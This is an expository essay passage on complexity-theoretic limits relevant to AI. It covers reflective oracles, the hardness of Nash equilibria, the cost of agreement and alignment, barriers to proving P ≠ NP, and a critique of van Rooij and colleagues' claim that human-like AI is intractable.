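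Matching pennies shows why two players cannot always predict each other perfectly. Each player shows heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If both players could predict each other's choice with certainty, the loser would always want to switch. The players can have consistent beliefs only if those beliefs leave some uncertainty about what they will do.

### Reflective oracles

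A reflective oracle builds in this uncertainty. It answers questions of the form "does program $p$ output 1 with probability above $q$?", where $p$ may use randomness and consult the oracle itself. For a program that always halts with output 0 or 1, the oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is above $q$ and "no" if it is below. If the probability is exactly $q$, the oracle may answer at random, with any probability of answering "yes".

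A short program can ask the oracle whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above 0.8, and then do the opposite, outputting 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong, since the program would never output 1 after a "yes" and always output 1 after a "no". But if the oracle answers "yes" 20% of the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.8, and at exactly that threshold the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. A fixed-point theorem similar to Brouwer's shows that an oracle can answer consistently for all programs at once.

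Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein used such oracles in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Their class of environments contains every environment that a program with access to the oracle can compute, and the prior can be any that a program can approximate from below. They prove that the best policy for an agent with such a prior is also computable with the oracle, so an environment that contains other such agents belongs to the class.

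To choose between left and right, the agent asks the oracle about a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(V_{\text{left}} - V_{\text{right}}),$$

where $V$ is the expected value of each action, between 0 and 1. If left is worth 0.7 and right 0.5, this probability is 0.6. The oracle confirms that it is above ½, and the agent goes left. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but then either action is optimal. The agent never has to find out whether two values are exactly equal, which was the difficulty with computing an exactly optimal AIXI.

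No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle. Suppose a program P were one. Then another program, Q, could compute how likely P is to answer "yes" when asked whether Q outputs 1 with probability above ½. Q outputs 0 if "yes" is the more likely answer and 1 otherwise. Since Q always halts with the same output, a reflective oracle would have to answer this question correctly every time, but P would be wrong at least half the time.

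However, some reflective oracles are limit computable (Δ₂). According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, the resulting class with a grain of truth is too. So modelling agents as powerful as oneself doesn't require a higher level of the arithmetical hierarchy than Solomonoff induction does.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, notes that the 2016 paper didn't fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and supplies one. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with beliefs over this class converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium. In an unknown game, a Bayesian player may never explore enough to learn the rules, as AIXI's dogmatic prior illustrates. The convergence theorem for unknown games therefore uses Thompson sampling, in which a player picks an environment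 at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then picks again. Such players converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium in any computable game.

These results assume that all players consult the same reflective oracle. There are many such oracles, and they can resolve the same game differently, so sharing one determines in advance which consistent set of expectations the players will have. The theorems don't explain how separate agents would come to share an oracle.

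### The complexity of Nash equilibrium

Complexity theorists can say more about how hard it is to find a fixed point for a single finite game whose rules everyone knows. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for each player to choose heads with probability one half. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise. His proof also uses a fixed-point theorem, but the theorem doesn't provide a fast way to find an equilibrium.

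NP-hardness doesn't fit this problem, because "does this game have an equilibrium?" always has the answer "yes". Finding an equilibrium could still be hard, but Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou showed that it can't be NP-hard unless NP equals coNP. That would mean that every 3SAT problem without a solution has a short proof that there is none, which most theorists doubt. Suppose a reduction turned 3SAT problems into games, so that any equilibrium revealed whether the 3SAT problem has a solution. For an unsolvable problem, the equilibrium itself would then be such a proof, since it is easy to check. (For games with three or more players, one uses approximate equilibria, because exact ones may involve irrational numbers.)

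Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD in 1994 for problems of this kind. Its defining problem involves a huge, finite collection of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. Given a point with an arrow out but none in, the task is to find another point at the end of a path. Such a point must exist because the path from the given point cannot loop, so it has to stop somewhere. A short program calculates the neighbours of any point, but with 100-bit labels there are about $10^{30}$ points, and following the path could take that many steps. PPAD contains every search problem that reduces to this one, including finding approximate Brouwer fixed points.

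Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved in 2005 and 2006 that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with more than two players. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended this to two players. A fast algorithm for two-player games would therefore give fast algorithms for every problem in PPAD. Nobody has proved that such an algorithm is impossible. One exists if P equals NP, and one might exist even if P and NP differ, so PPAD-hardness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness.

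Some related questions are NP-hard, such as whether a game has an equilibrium in which the players' total payoff reaches a given amount. The answer to these questions can be "no", so the objection above doesn't apply.

Accepting an approximate equilibrium makes the problem a little easier. For two players with $n$ actions each and a fixed ε, an algorithm by Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta finds an ε-equilibrium in time $n^{O(\log n)}$. This is less than exponential but still too slow for large games. For example, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$ when $n = 1{,}000$. Aviad Rubinstein showed in 2016 that no algorithm can do much better, under an assumption about PPAD modelled on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Since Brunner and colleagues treat the original hypothesis as false, someone would have to check whether Rubinstein's version could still hold.

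Other restrictions make equilibria easier to find. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, as in matching pennies, linear programming finds an equilibrium in polynomial time. It also finds a correlated equilibrium of any two-player game in polynomial time. In a correlated equilibrium, a trusted device privately recommends an action to each player, and neither gains by ignoring the recommendation.

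PPAD-hardness also limits how fast players can learn. Suppose simple rules for adjusting one's play always led to a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game after a polynomial number of rounds. Simulating players who follow these rules would then be a fast way to find an equilibrium. So if PPAD contains hard problems, no such rules work in every game.

### The cost of reaching agreement

Two agents who want to share what they know have an easier task than opponents, but even honest agents need time to agree. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two Bayesians with the same prior can't agree to disagree. If their current estimates are common knowledge (both know them, both know that both know them, and so on), the estimates must be equal. The theorem puts no limit on how long the agents must talk to reach agreement.

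Scott Aaronson showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) that two agents need to exchange only on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ bits to agree, with high probability, to within ε on the expected value of a quantity between 0 and 1. The bound doesn't depend on how much each agent knows. Roughly, whenever one agent's message reveals a disagreement larger than ε, the other learns enough to reduce its expected squared error by about $\varepsilon^2$. That error starts at 1 or less, so this can happen only about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times, which is on the order of 100 times for ε = 0.1.

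Calculating what to say is much harder. A Bayesian has to infer what the other agent knows from its messages, and this kind of inference is NP-hard in general. Aaronson also designed a protocol that agents with limited computation can imitate by random sampling, if they can sample from their initial beliefs. An observer who saw their knowledge and a transcript of the conversation couldn't distinguish them from perfect Bayesians. The time this takes is exponential in $1/\varepsilon^6$, though not in the amount they know. For ε = 0.1, the exponent is on the order of a million.

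Aran Nayebi extended this analysis to alignment in 2025, treating it as a problem in which $N$ agents, including humans, must agree to within ε on $M$ objectives. His agents needn't start with the same prior. He proved that in some cases they have to exchange at least on the order of

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits, however much computing power they have. He concludes that aligning an AI system with all human values at once is intractable, and that people have to decide which objectives matter most.

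This barrier is prohibitive only if $M$ or $N$ is astronomically large, for example if every possible situation has its own objective. With 10 agents, 1,000 objectives and ε = 0.01, the lower bound is about 660,000 bits (ignoring the constant factor), less than the size of a typical photo file.

Nayebi's upper bounds grow much faster. For agents with unlimited computation, the time his protocol needs grows in proportion to the number of possible states of the task, which doubles with each yes/no feature added. For agents with limited computation and noisy messages, the time can be exponential in the number of states. A better protocol might need far less time on tasks with a simple structure.

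## Why do most of these results depend on unproved assumptions?

Some of the limits described so far are theorems with no conditions attached. Others hold only if a conjecture is true, and some of the conjectures are safer than others. Nearly all the claims fit into three groups:

| What the claim rests on | Examples |
|---|---|
| Proof alone | $M$ and AIXI are uncomputable. Every predictor that halts fails on some simple sequence. No program computes a logical inductor's prices in polynomial time. Planning for a network of queues, or for two agents with separate observations, has no polynomial-time algorithm. |
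| P ≠ NP | No fast algorithm computes every probability in a Bayesian network, finds the most probable explanation, or plans for an agent that sees nothing or only part of the state. |
| One-way functions exist | No efficient program extrapolates the output of every efficient source. No efficient program computes $K^t$ correctly on nearly all strings. |

If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, and if P ≠ NP, then P ≠ PSPACE. The claim that planning is hard for an agent that cannot see the whole state assumes only P ≠ PSPACE, so it is safer than the claims next to it in the table. The claim about extrapolation is the least secure, because it relies on one-way functions and could be false even if P ≠ NP. Nash equilibrium does not fit in the table because the hardness of finding one depends on a separate assumption about PPAD.

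Whether two definitions agree can also depend on an unproved assumption. One can measure the information per bit in an infinite sequence by how far programs can compress its opening, or by how well a gambler can do betting on its next bits. The two measures agree when computation is unlimited, and also when programs and gamblers may use only polynomial memory. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (Nandakumar, Pulari and colleagues, 2024) proves that they differ for some sequences under a polynomial time limit if one-way functions exist.

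### The time hierarchy theorem

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in the 1960s that P differs from EXP. *P ?= NP* (Aaronson, 2017), a survey of the P versus NP problem, presents the proof as a scaled-down version of Turing's argument about halting. The proof uses the question of whether a program halts on a given input within $2^n$ steps, where the input includes $n$ zeros so that its length is at least $n$. This question belongs to EXP because running the program for $2^n$ steps answers it.

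If a tester could decide in polynomial time whether a program halts within $2^n$ steps, one could write a program B that takes a program $p$ and $n$ zeros and uses the tester to check whether $p$, given its own code and the same zeros, halts within $2^n$ steps. B loops forever if $p$ does, and halts if $p$ doesn't. When B is given its own code and $n$ zeros, both possible answers lead to a contradiction for large enough $n$. If B halts within $2^n$ steps, then it loops forever. If it doesn't, then it halts as soon as the tester finishes, which takes only polynomial time and so fewer than $2^n$ steps. For example, if B needs $n^{10}$ steps, this holds for every $n$ from 59 upwards. The tester therefore can't exist.

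A fast algorithm for any EXP-complete problem, such as running a network of queues optimally, could also test whether any given program halts within an exponential number of steps. No fast algorithm can do that, so we can prove that EXP-complete problems are hard without assuming a conjecture. The same argument shows that some problems can be solved in $n^{100}$ steps but not in $n^{99}$, and a version for memory shows that more memory solves more problems.

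Even when a hierarchy theorem shows that two classes differ, it may not show which one contains a problem the other lacks. This is still unknown for P and the class of problems solvable with memory proportional to $n$. The two must differ because, if they were equal, one could pad every input with zeros to show that P also equals the class for memory proportional to $n^2$. The two memory classes would then be equal, which the hierarchy theorem for memory rules out.

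Diagonalization needs enough time to run every program under consideration and then give the opposite answer. EXP allows enough time to do this for every program in P because $2^n$ eventually exceeds every polynomial. For a problem in NP, the time for checking a proof has a fixed polynomial limit, say $n^5$, but an algorithm in P may take $n^6$ or $n^{60}$ steps. A checker that tries to run all such algorithms will therefore run out of time.

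### Relativisation and algebrisation

The proof above uses diagonalisation (running a program and reversing its result). It only runs programs and never uses anything about how they work, so it stays valid if every program may consult the same oracle. Theorists say that such a proof relativises. Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed in 1975 that no relativising proof can settle whether P equals NP, however cleverly it uses diagonalisation. A relativising proof of either P = NP or P ≠ NP would have to work for every oracle.

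Baker, Gill and Solovay found one oracle for which P equals NP and another for which they differ. The first oracle solves a PSPACE-complete problem, so a polynomial-time program that uses it can solve every problem in PSPACE. Checking proofs with the oracle's help doesn't make any more problems solvable, because a program with polynomial memory could try all the proofs one by one. So P and NP are equal for programs that have this oracle.

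Their other oracle contains at most one secret string of each length and confirms it when a program queries it. Whether a secret string of length $n$ exists is an NP-type question, because the string itself proves a "yes". But a program can only find the string by guessing. At length 100 there are about $10^{30}$ candidates, so a million guesses have about a $10^{-24}$ chance of success. For programs with a suitable oracle of this kind, P and NP differ.

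Theorists got past this barrier around 1990 with a method called arithmetisation, which does use a formula's internal structure. It replaces true with 1, false with 0, "$x$ and $y$" with $xy$, and "not $x$" with $1-x$. "$x$ or $y$" then becomes $1-(1-x)(1-y)$, which correctly gives 1 when $x=1$ and $y=0$. One can also put in $x=3$ and $y=5$, which gives $-7$. Such values have no meaning in logic, but they help expose false claims, because two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points. Adi Shamir used the method to prove that a powerful but untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of any true answer to a PSPACE question by replying to random challenges. This theorem, IP = PSPACE, fails for some oracles, so its proof doesn't relativise.

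In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that arithmetisation isn't enough to settle whether P = NP either. They let programs query an oracle at values other than 0 and 1, such as 3 and 5, through a polynomial that extends its ordinary answers. IP = PSPACE still holds in this setting, but P and NP are equal for some of these oracles and different for others. Any proof that settles the question must therefore use something that doesn't "algebrise", or carry over to such oracles.

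The scope of this barrier is less clear-cut. In *Barriers to snarky blogging*, Aaronson describes algebrising techniques as roughly the relativising ones plus those that resemble the proof of IP = PSPACE, but some results outside that description also algebrise. MIP = NEXP, a similar theorem about several provers questioned separately, has a proof that partly relies on the same polynomials, yet in one natural sense it doesn't algebrise. Whether it does depends on how the programs may access the oracle.

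### Circuits and natural proofs

Another approach is to study circuits, which are networks of simple gates (and, or, not) that compute a function of a fixed number of bits. Every polynomial-time algorithm yields circuits of polynomial size, one for each input length. Showing that some NP problem needs circuits of superpolynomial size would therefore prove P ≠ NP.

Almost every yes/no function of $n$ bits needs a circuit with roughly $2^n/n$ gates. Claude Shannon showed this in 1949 by counting. There are $2^{2^n}$ such functions but fewer than $(n+T)^{2T}$ circuits with up to $T$ gates. For $n = 20$ and $T = 10{,}000$, these circuits can compute fewer than one in $2^{700{,}000}$ of the functions. But the counting argument doesn't identify any specific hard function, and it doesn't show whether 3SAT is one.

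Progress with specific functions has been slow. In 2022 Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang proved that a certain function of $n$ bits needs about $3.1n$ gates, the record for general circuits at the time. For 1,000 bits, that is 3,100 gates. Separating P from NP this way requires a bound that grows faster than every power of $n$. Aaronson noted in 2017 that nobody had even ruled out that NP equals LOGSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input size.

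Theorists can prove much more about restricted circuits. For example, circuits with a fixed number of layers, however large $n$ is, must be enormous to compute the parity function, which tells whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. This is because setting most of the inputs at random usually makes a small circuit of this kind constant, while parity still depends on every remaining input.

In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich explained why such arguments don't extend to general circuits. A proof of this type finds a property, such as "doesn't become constant when most inputs are set", that meets three conditions:

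- No function with small circuits has the property.
- A good share of all functions have it.
- A program can check for it in time polynomial in the size of the function's full table of $2^n$ values.

Razborov and Rudich called proofs of this type natural. A natural proof against general circuits would break cryptography. Cryptographers can build pseudorandom functions, which a small circuit can compute from a secret key but which look random to anyone without the key. A truly random function would often have the property used in the proof, while a pseudorandom function never would, so checking for the property would distinguish the two. This check takes exponential time in $n$, so the barrier requires pseudorandom functions that withstand attacks running for that long. That is a stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions.

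The natural proofs barrier itself depends on the assumption that cryptography is as strong as its users hope. If it is, P ≠ NP, but no natural proof can show this by way of circuits. The barrier disappears if the assumption is false, but the claim that universal prediction is hard may disappear with it. Karchmer (2023), in *Distributional PAC-Learning from Nisan’s Natural Proofs*, reports a 2016 result by Marco Carmosino and colleagues that turns natural proofs against a type of circuit into efficient algorithms for learning such circuits. The result covers only certain circuit types, and it requires uniformly distributed examples and a learner that can query the circuit's output on any input. Karchmer points out that if it held for every type of circuit and every distribution of examples, standard assumptions in lattice-based cryptography would be false.

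Ryan Williams found a way around these barriers in 2010. He designed an algorithm for ACC⁰ circuits, which are shallow circuits that may include gates for counting modulo a fixed number. The algorithm tests whether such a circuit ever outputs 1, slightly faster than trying every input. If small ACC⁰ circuits could solve every problem in NEXP, one could guess the circuits, check them with this algorithm, and solve some problems in NEXP faster than the hierarchy theorem for guess-and-check computation allows. So NEXP must contain problems that small ACC⁰ circuits can't solve. Aaronson, in *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, takes the effort this proof required as a weak hint of what proving P ≠ NP would take, since the proof separates only a huge class from a very small one.

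Aaronson's survey gives a less technical reason for the difficulty: there are many clever ways to avoid brute-force search. For example, 3SAT becomes easy when each condition has only two alternatives. If each condition is instead an equation about whether a sum is odd or even, school algebra is enough to solve it. Nearly any proposed reason for 3SAT being hard would apply equally to these easy variants, and so must be wrong.

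### From worst-case to average-case hardness

A proof of P ≠ NP would establish only worst-case hardness, but the claims about prediction need average-case hardness. The obvious way to derive average-case hardness from worst-case hardness is a reduction that uses an algorithm for *most* instances of some other NP problem to solve *any* 3SAT instance.

Such reductions exist for some problems, including the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find $x$ given $g^x$ in a suitable finite number system. Multiplying $g^x$ by $g^r$ for a random $r$ turns any instance into a uniformly random one, and subtracting $r$ from the new instance's solution recovers $x$. An algorithm that works on most instances can therefore solve them all. But nobody has shown that the discrete logarithm problem is NP-hard.

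There is evidence that the simplest reductions can't work for NP-complete problems. Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow considered reductions whose questions are all chosen in advance, each from the same distribution. Suppose 30% of the questions in that distribution have the answer "yes", and a prover wants to convince a sceptic that some 3SAT problem has no solution. The sceptic runs the reduction many times and sends the prover 10,000 questions. The prover has to attach a proof to each "yes", so it can't fake any. If it answers "no" to many questions whose true answer is "yes", the number of "yes" answers will fall well short of the expected 3,000. The sceptic can therefore trust nearly all the answers and use them to complete the reduction.

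3SAT problems with no solution would then have short interactive proofs, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. This hierarchy extends NP by alternating "there is" and "for every", much like the arithmetical hierarchy, but only over strings of polynomial length. It collapses if one of its levels contains all the higher ones. Most theorists doubt that it collapses, but no one has proved that it doesn't, so this obstacle is conditional too.

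In *Average-Case Complexity*, Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) describe how they extended the argument to questions from any distribution, as long as the reduction fixes those questions in advance and works with every algorithm that is good on average. Two routes remain open, since a reduction could choose later questions based on earlier answers or use the average-case algorithm's code instead of only its output.

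Learning has similar obstacles. In Leslie Valiant's standard model, PAC learning, the learner sees random examples labeled by an unknown function from a given class. It must produce a rule that labels nearly all further examples correctly, whatever distribution the examples come from. If the rule must have a prescribed form, learning can be NP-hard. In 2008, Applebaum, Barak and Xiao asked in *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions* whether P ≠ NP also makes learning hard when the rule may be any efficient program.

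"On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions" (2008) shows that an ordinary reduction from an NP-complete problem to learning would collapse the polynomial hierarchy if the learner may output any efficient hypothesis. Apparently, all NP-hardness results for learning at the time used this type of reduction. A reduction that queries the learner in a constant number of rounds would instead turn any NP problem that is hard on average into a one-way function. That would rule out Pessiland, the hypothetical world with such problems but no cryptography.

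The argument resembles universal extrapolation. The reduction has to generate labelled examples for the learner with an efficient random process. If there are no one-way functions, one can label a new example by inverting this process and reading off the label that comes with the example. Inversion therefore replaces the learner, and the reduction works without one for most 3SAT problems.

Applebaum and colleagues couldn't rule out reductions with unlimited rounds. If one-way functions exist, learning is hard, and the claim that P ≠ NP implies this is trivially true. So no one could show outright that the claim is false unless cryptography is impossible.

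In *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2021) studied worst-case learning under the assumption that NP problems are easy on average, without undetected errors. Under this assumption, their learner can learn every function with small circuits, on every distribution of examples that an efficient process can sample, though it takes longer if the process is more complex.

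The proof relativises, meaning it still works if every algorithm is given access to the same oracle. No relativising proof can remove the restriction on distributions, because there is an oracle for which the entire polynomial hierarchy is easy on average but PAC learning is still hard. Learning remains hard even if the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing, may ask for the label of any example, and may take almost $2^{n/\log n}$ steps. This may not be true without the oracle, so a proof that doesn't relativise might still remove the restriction.

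The time limit is close to the best possible. Hirahara had proved earlier in 2021 that if the whole hierarchy is easy on average, an algorithm can solve all its problems in the *worst* case in time $2^{O(n/\log n)}$. For $n = 1{,}000$, the exponent is about 100 instead of 1,000, ignoring the constant. His reduction doesn't treat the average-case algorithm as a black box, so it is of a kind that Bogdanov and Trevisan's result doesn't rule out.

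### Could the conjectures be unprovable?

After fifty years without a proof, some people suspect that P ≠ NP is independent of the usual axioms of mathematics, meaning the axioms can neither prove nor refute it. Aaronson thinks this is unlikely. Independence results for strong axiom systems mostly concern infinite sets or statements about the systems themselves, whereas a polynomial-time algorithm for 3SAT either exists or doesn't.

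Shai Ben-David and Shai Halevi showed that if the usual methods for proving independence could prove P ≠ NP independent, then P would almost equal NP, in the sense that some algorithm would solve NP-complete problems in time $n^{\alpha(n)}$ for infinitely many input lengths $n$. The function $\alpha$ grows without limit, but so slowly that it never exceeds 4 for any input that could fit in the observable universe.

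More is known about weaker systems that formalise reasoning about efficiently computable objects. Aaronson's *Is P Versus NP Formally Independent?* surveys the early results. In 1995 Razborov proved that, if strong enough pseudorandom generators exist, one of these systems can't prove that 3SAT needs circuits larger than every polynomial. His argument resembles the one behind the natural proofs barrier. In 2021 Ján Pich and Rahul Santhanam showed, without any unproved assumption, that PV, a theory of polynomial-time reasoning, can't prove certain very strong lower bounds for NP problems. These bounds require hardness on average against an unusually powerful type of circuit. P ≠ NP is a much weaker statement, so PV might still prove it, and ordinary mathematics is far stronger than PV.

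In the preprint *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints*, Monroe (2026) asks whether complexity theory needs new axioms. The main theorem is about proof systems for tautologies, which are formulas true under every assignment. A proof system is optimal if its shortest proofs are never more than polynomially longer than those of any other system. Most theorists believe none is optimal, which is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP.

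Monroe restates this belief in terms of the Busy Beaver number BB($k$), the most steps that any $k$-state Turing machine takes before halting. Knowing BB($k$) is enough to determine which $k$-state machines halt. For large $k$, the $k$-state machines include one that searches for a contradiction in a given theory. Adding the true value of BB($k$) as an axiom to a basic theory of arithmetic gives an enlarged theory for each $k$. Monroe proves that no proof system is optimal if and only if every sound theory of a certain kind lacks, for all large enough $k$, proofs of length polynomial in $n$ that the enlarged theory is free of contradictions with up to $n$ symbols.

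The equivalence may turn out to be useful, but it replaces one unproved statement with another. Monroe also conjectures that adding "$x$ is random" as an axiom creates the same difficulty for nearly every long string $x$. An argument like the one behind Legg's corollary about unprovable predictors shows that a fixed theory can prove only finitely many statements of this form. But a theory's inability to prove a fact doesn't imply that its other proofs are long, and the revised preprint refutes an earlier conjecture that linked the two too closely. Monroe doesn't claim independence from the standard axioms. To be accepted, a new axiom would also have to explain things it wasn't designed to explain, and so far this one hasn't. The preprint gives no good reason to think that ordinary mathematics is too weak to prove P ≠ NP.

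### How good is the evidence?

Most theorists believe P ≠ NP even without a proof. In William Gasarch's 2002 poll, 61 respondents thought that P and NP differ and 9 thought they are equal. In his 2012 poll, the numbers were 126 and 9. Donald Knuth is among the dissenters. The polls add little evidence of their own, because the respondents were all judging the same record of failed attempts.

Such a record does seem to count as evidence, because P ≠ NP could have been refuted thousands of times. Researchers have found thousands of NP-complete problems and thousands of problems in P, and a single problem on both lists would prove P = NP. In *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*, Aaronson answers the physicist Luboš Motl, who gives the Riemann hypothesis a 99.9% chance of being true but denies that partial evidence can exist in discrete mathematics, because its objects are so arbitrary.

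Some problems known to have fast algorithms are remarkably similar to problems known to be NP-hard. When all the conditions in a 3SAT problem can be satisfied together, a fast algorithm can satisfy seven eighths of them, but by Håstad's theorem, satisfying any larger fixed fraction is NP-hard. Valiant found a problem of counting the solutions to a restricted type of formula where an algorithm can quickly find the count's remainder after division by 7, but finding the remainder after division by 2 is NP-hard. If P equals NP, it is a strange coincidence that no problem has been shown to be both NP-hard and quickly solvable.

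Lipton, who is agnostic about whether P equals NP, recalls in *Could We Have Felt Evidence For SDP ≠ P?* (2014) that experts were surprised in 1979, when Leonid Khachiyan published the first algorithm for linear programming with a proven polynomial running time. But engineers had already been solving large linear programs for decades, which was a clue that such an algorithm might exist. Aaronson points out that half a century of software development has produced no similar clue that arbitrary one-way functions can be inverted efficiently. The lack of a proof that P ≠ NP is less puzzling, since lower bounds are hard to prove even for toy versions of the problem.

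The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a more worrying precedent. It too rested on decades of failed attempts to find faster algorithms, until AI systems recently disproved it. But it was a much more precise claim than P ≠ NP, and the new algorithms for 3SAT are still far from polynomial. P ≠ NP therefore loses less support than conjectures about exact running times do. Still, the failures of human researchers are now weaker evidence about what a search by machines might find.

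Cryptography provides the main evidence that one-way functions exist, though individual ciphers are sometimes broken. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a candidate for protecting data against quantum computers, in about an hour on a single processor core. Liu and Pass note that a quantum computer could break the candidates based on factoring and discrete logarithms. Those based on lattices have no known quantum attack of this kind. Many ciphers scramble their input repeatedly and have no mathematical structure for an attacker to exploit.

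One-way functions could exist even if any one of these candidates failed. Levin constructed a universal function that runs every short program on part of its input and is one-way if any function is. If one-way functions don't exist, some efficient algorithm inverts Levin's function, at least at infinitely many input lengths, and that algorithm would help break every other candidate. This would be far more surprising than the failure of a single cipher, but no theorem rules it out.

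## When does a hardness theorem apply to a machine that could be built?

A proof that P ≠ NP would show that no program solves every 3SAT problem in polynomial time, but it wouldn't show that any particular machine will fail at its job. To derive a limit on AI from such a theorem, one also has to show that the machine's task is the one the theorem is about. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) is an unusually ambitious attempt by cognitive scientists to do this. It claims to prove that creating human-like cognition is intractable, so that any AI systems built within the next few decades will be "at best decoys". The theorem behind this claim looks sound, but it isn't about human behaviour.

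### The AI-by-Learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like program from examples of human behaviour. They give the engineer perfect data and allow any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. They also grant that cognition is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a human exists. They ask only how hard it is to find one.

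A situation $s$ is a string of $n$ bits and a behaviour is a string of $m$ bits. $B$ is the set of all behaviours, and $B_s$ contains those that a human might display in situation $s$. The engineer can draw samples of situations and behaviours from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and has to find a program of at most $K$ bits that does better than chance. Let $p$ be the probability that the program's response to a random situation is one that a human might give, and let $q$ be the same probability for a behaviour picked blindly from $B$. The requirement is

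$$p \ge q + \varepsilon(n).$$

If there are eight possible reactions to a greeting and two are appropriate, a random choice is appropriate a quarter of the time. The program has to beat this by a margin $\varepsilon(n)$, and the engineer has to succeed with probability at least $\delta(n)$. Both only need to be non-negligible, so a value of $1/n^2$ is enough, which is one in a million when $n = 1{,}000$. The engineer may fail almost every time, and a program that counts as a success may be barely better than guessing.

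### The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. An algorithm can draw samples $(x, y)$, where $x$ has $n$ bits and $y$ is a single bit. It also receives a number $k$ and a promise that one of these statements is true:

- Some efficient program of at most $k$ bits always computes $y$ correctly from $x$.
- No program of at most $k$ bits, however slow, is right with probability above $1/2 + 2^{-n^c}$, where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

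The algorithm has to decide which statement is true. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $c = 1/2$, the second statement means that no program this short is right more than about 50.00000003% of the time. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, even though one allows perfect prediction and the other allows almost nothing better than coin-flipping.

Van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would solve this problem too:

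1. Treat each $x$ as a situation and its $y$ as the only human-like behaviour, and set $K = k$.
2. Run the learning method many times on samples of $(x, y)$.
3. Test each resulting program on new samples and keep the best one.
4. If this program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, each run of the learning method has a non-negligible probability of finding a program that beats chance, so a polynomial number of runs will almost certainly produce one. If no good program exists, no program the method outputs can do noticeably better than chance. A fast learning method would therefore give fast randomised algorithms for all NP problems, which most theorists think is impossible.

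Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that existing AI systems don't match human behaviour even approximately, and that anyone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. They add that modelling the mind piece by piece wouldn't help, since a tractable way to build and combine the pieces would also be a tractable way to build the whole. If every apparent success is evidence of poor testing, no experiment could count against the conclusion, so the conclusion depends entirely on whether the theorem applies.

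### Guerzhoy's reply

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that van Rooij and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply, because $\mathcal{D}$ changes meaning partway through their argument. They introduce $\mathcal{D}$ as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it is any distribution that an efficient program can sample. A learning method might work well on human data and fail on the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance, and then the second step of the reduction would not hold.

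Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. A chess player's moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. Van Rooij and colleagues limit $\mathcal{D}$ to distributions that an efficient program can sample, but Guerzhoy points out that this still allows strings that hardly any human would produce.

He also shows that the same argument would make tasks that computers can already do intractable. The proof uses no facts about humans, so one could replace "human-like behaviour" with "the right label for a photograph in ImageNet", a well-known image collection. It would then be intractable to learn to classify ImageNet, but a neural network did so in 2012. Even learning whether an image is brighter or darker than average grey would be intractable, though a program can tell by averaging the pixels.

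A defender could correctly object that ImageNet is a single fixed collection, while NP-hardness is a property of problems with infinitely many inputs. But by the same reasoning, the theorem doesn't apply to one species' behaviour.

Guerzhoy argues that repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" in exact mathematical terms and then showing that the data it describes are hard to learn from. He doesn't claim that human behaviour is easy to learn. Algorithms that people can carry out, such as encrypting a message by hand, might provide hard cases. But people usually need pen and paper for this, and learning may become easy if the data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave out a secret key, no learner can predict the encrypted message, but nobody would consider that a failure of intelligence.

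A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, the type that succeeded on ImageNet, detect the same features everywhere in an image. This makes them good at learning from photographs, even though no learner is good at learning from every possible source. Nobody has proved that it is impossible to find a suitable bias for learning human behaviour.

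### Which steps survive?

The reduction still holds as a theorem about arbitrary sources. Unless NP problems have fast randomised algorithms, no efficient method that must output a program of at most $K$ bits can learn from every distribution that an efficient program can sample. Guerzhoy accepts the proof on this reading, but considers it well known that some efficient functions are unlearnable. The Dutch website Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk van Rooij gave that year, describes the result more cautiously, saying that learning a model of cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That is closer to what the proof shows, although assumptions about the data matter just as much.

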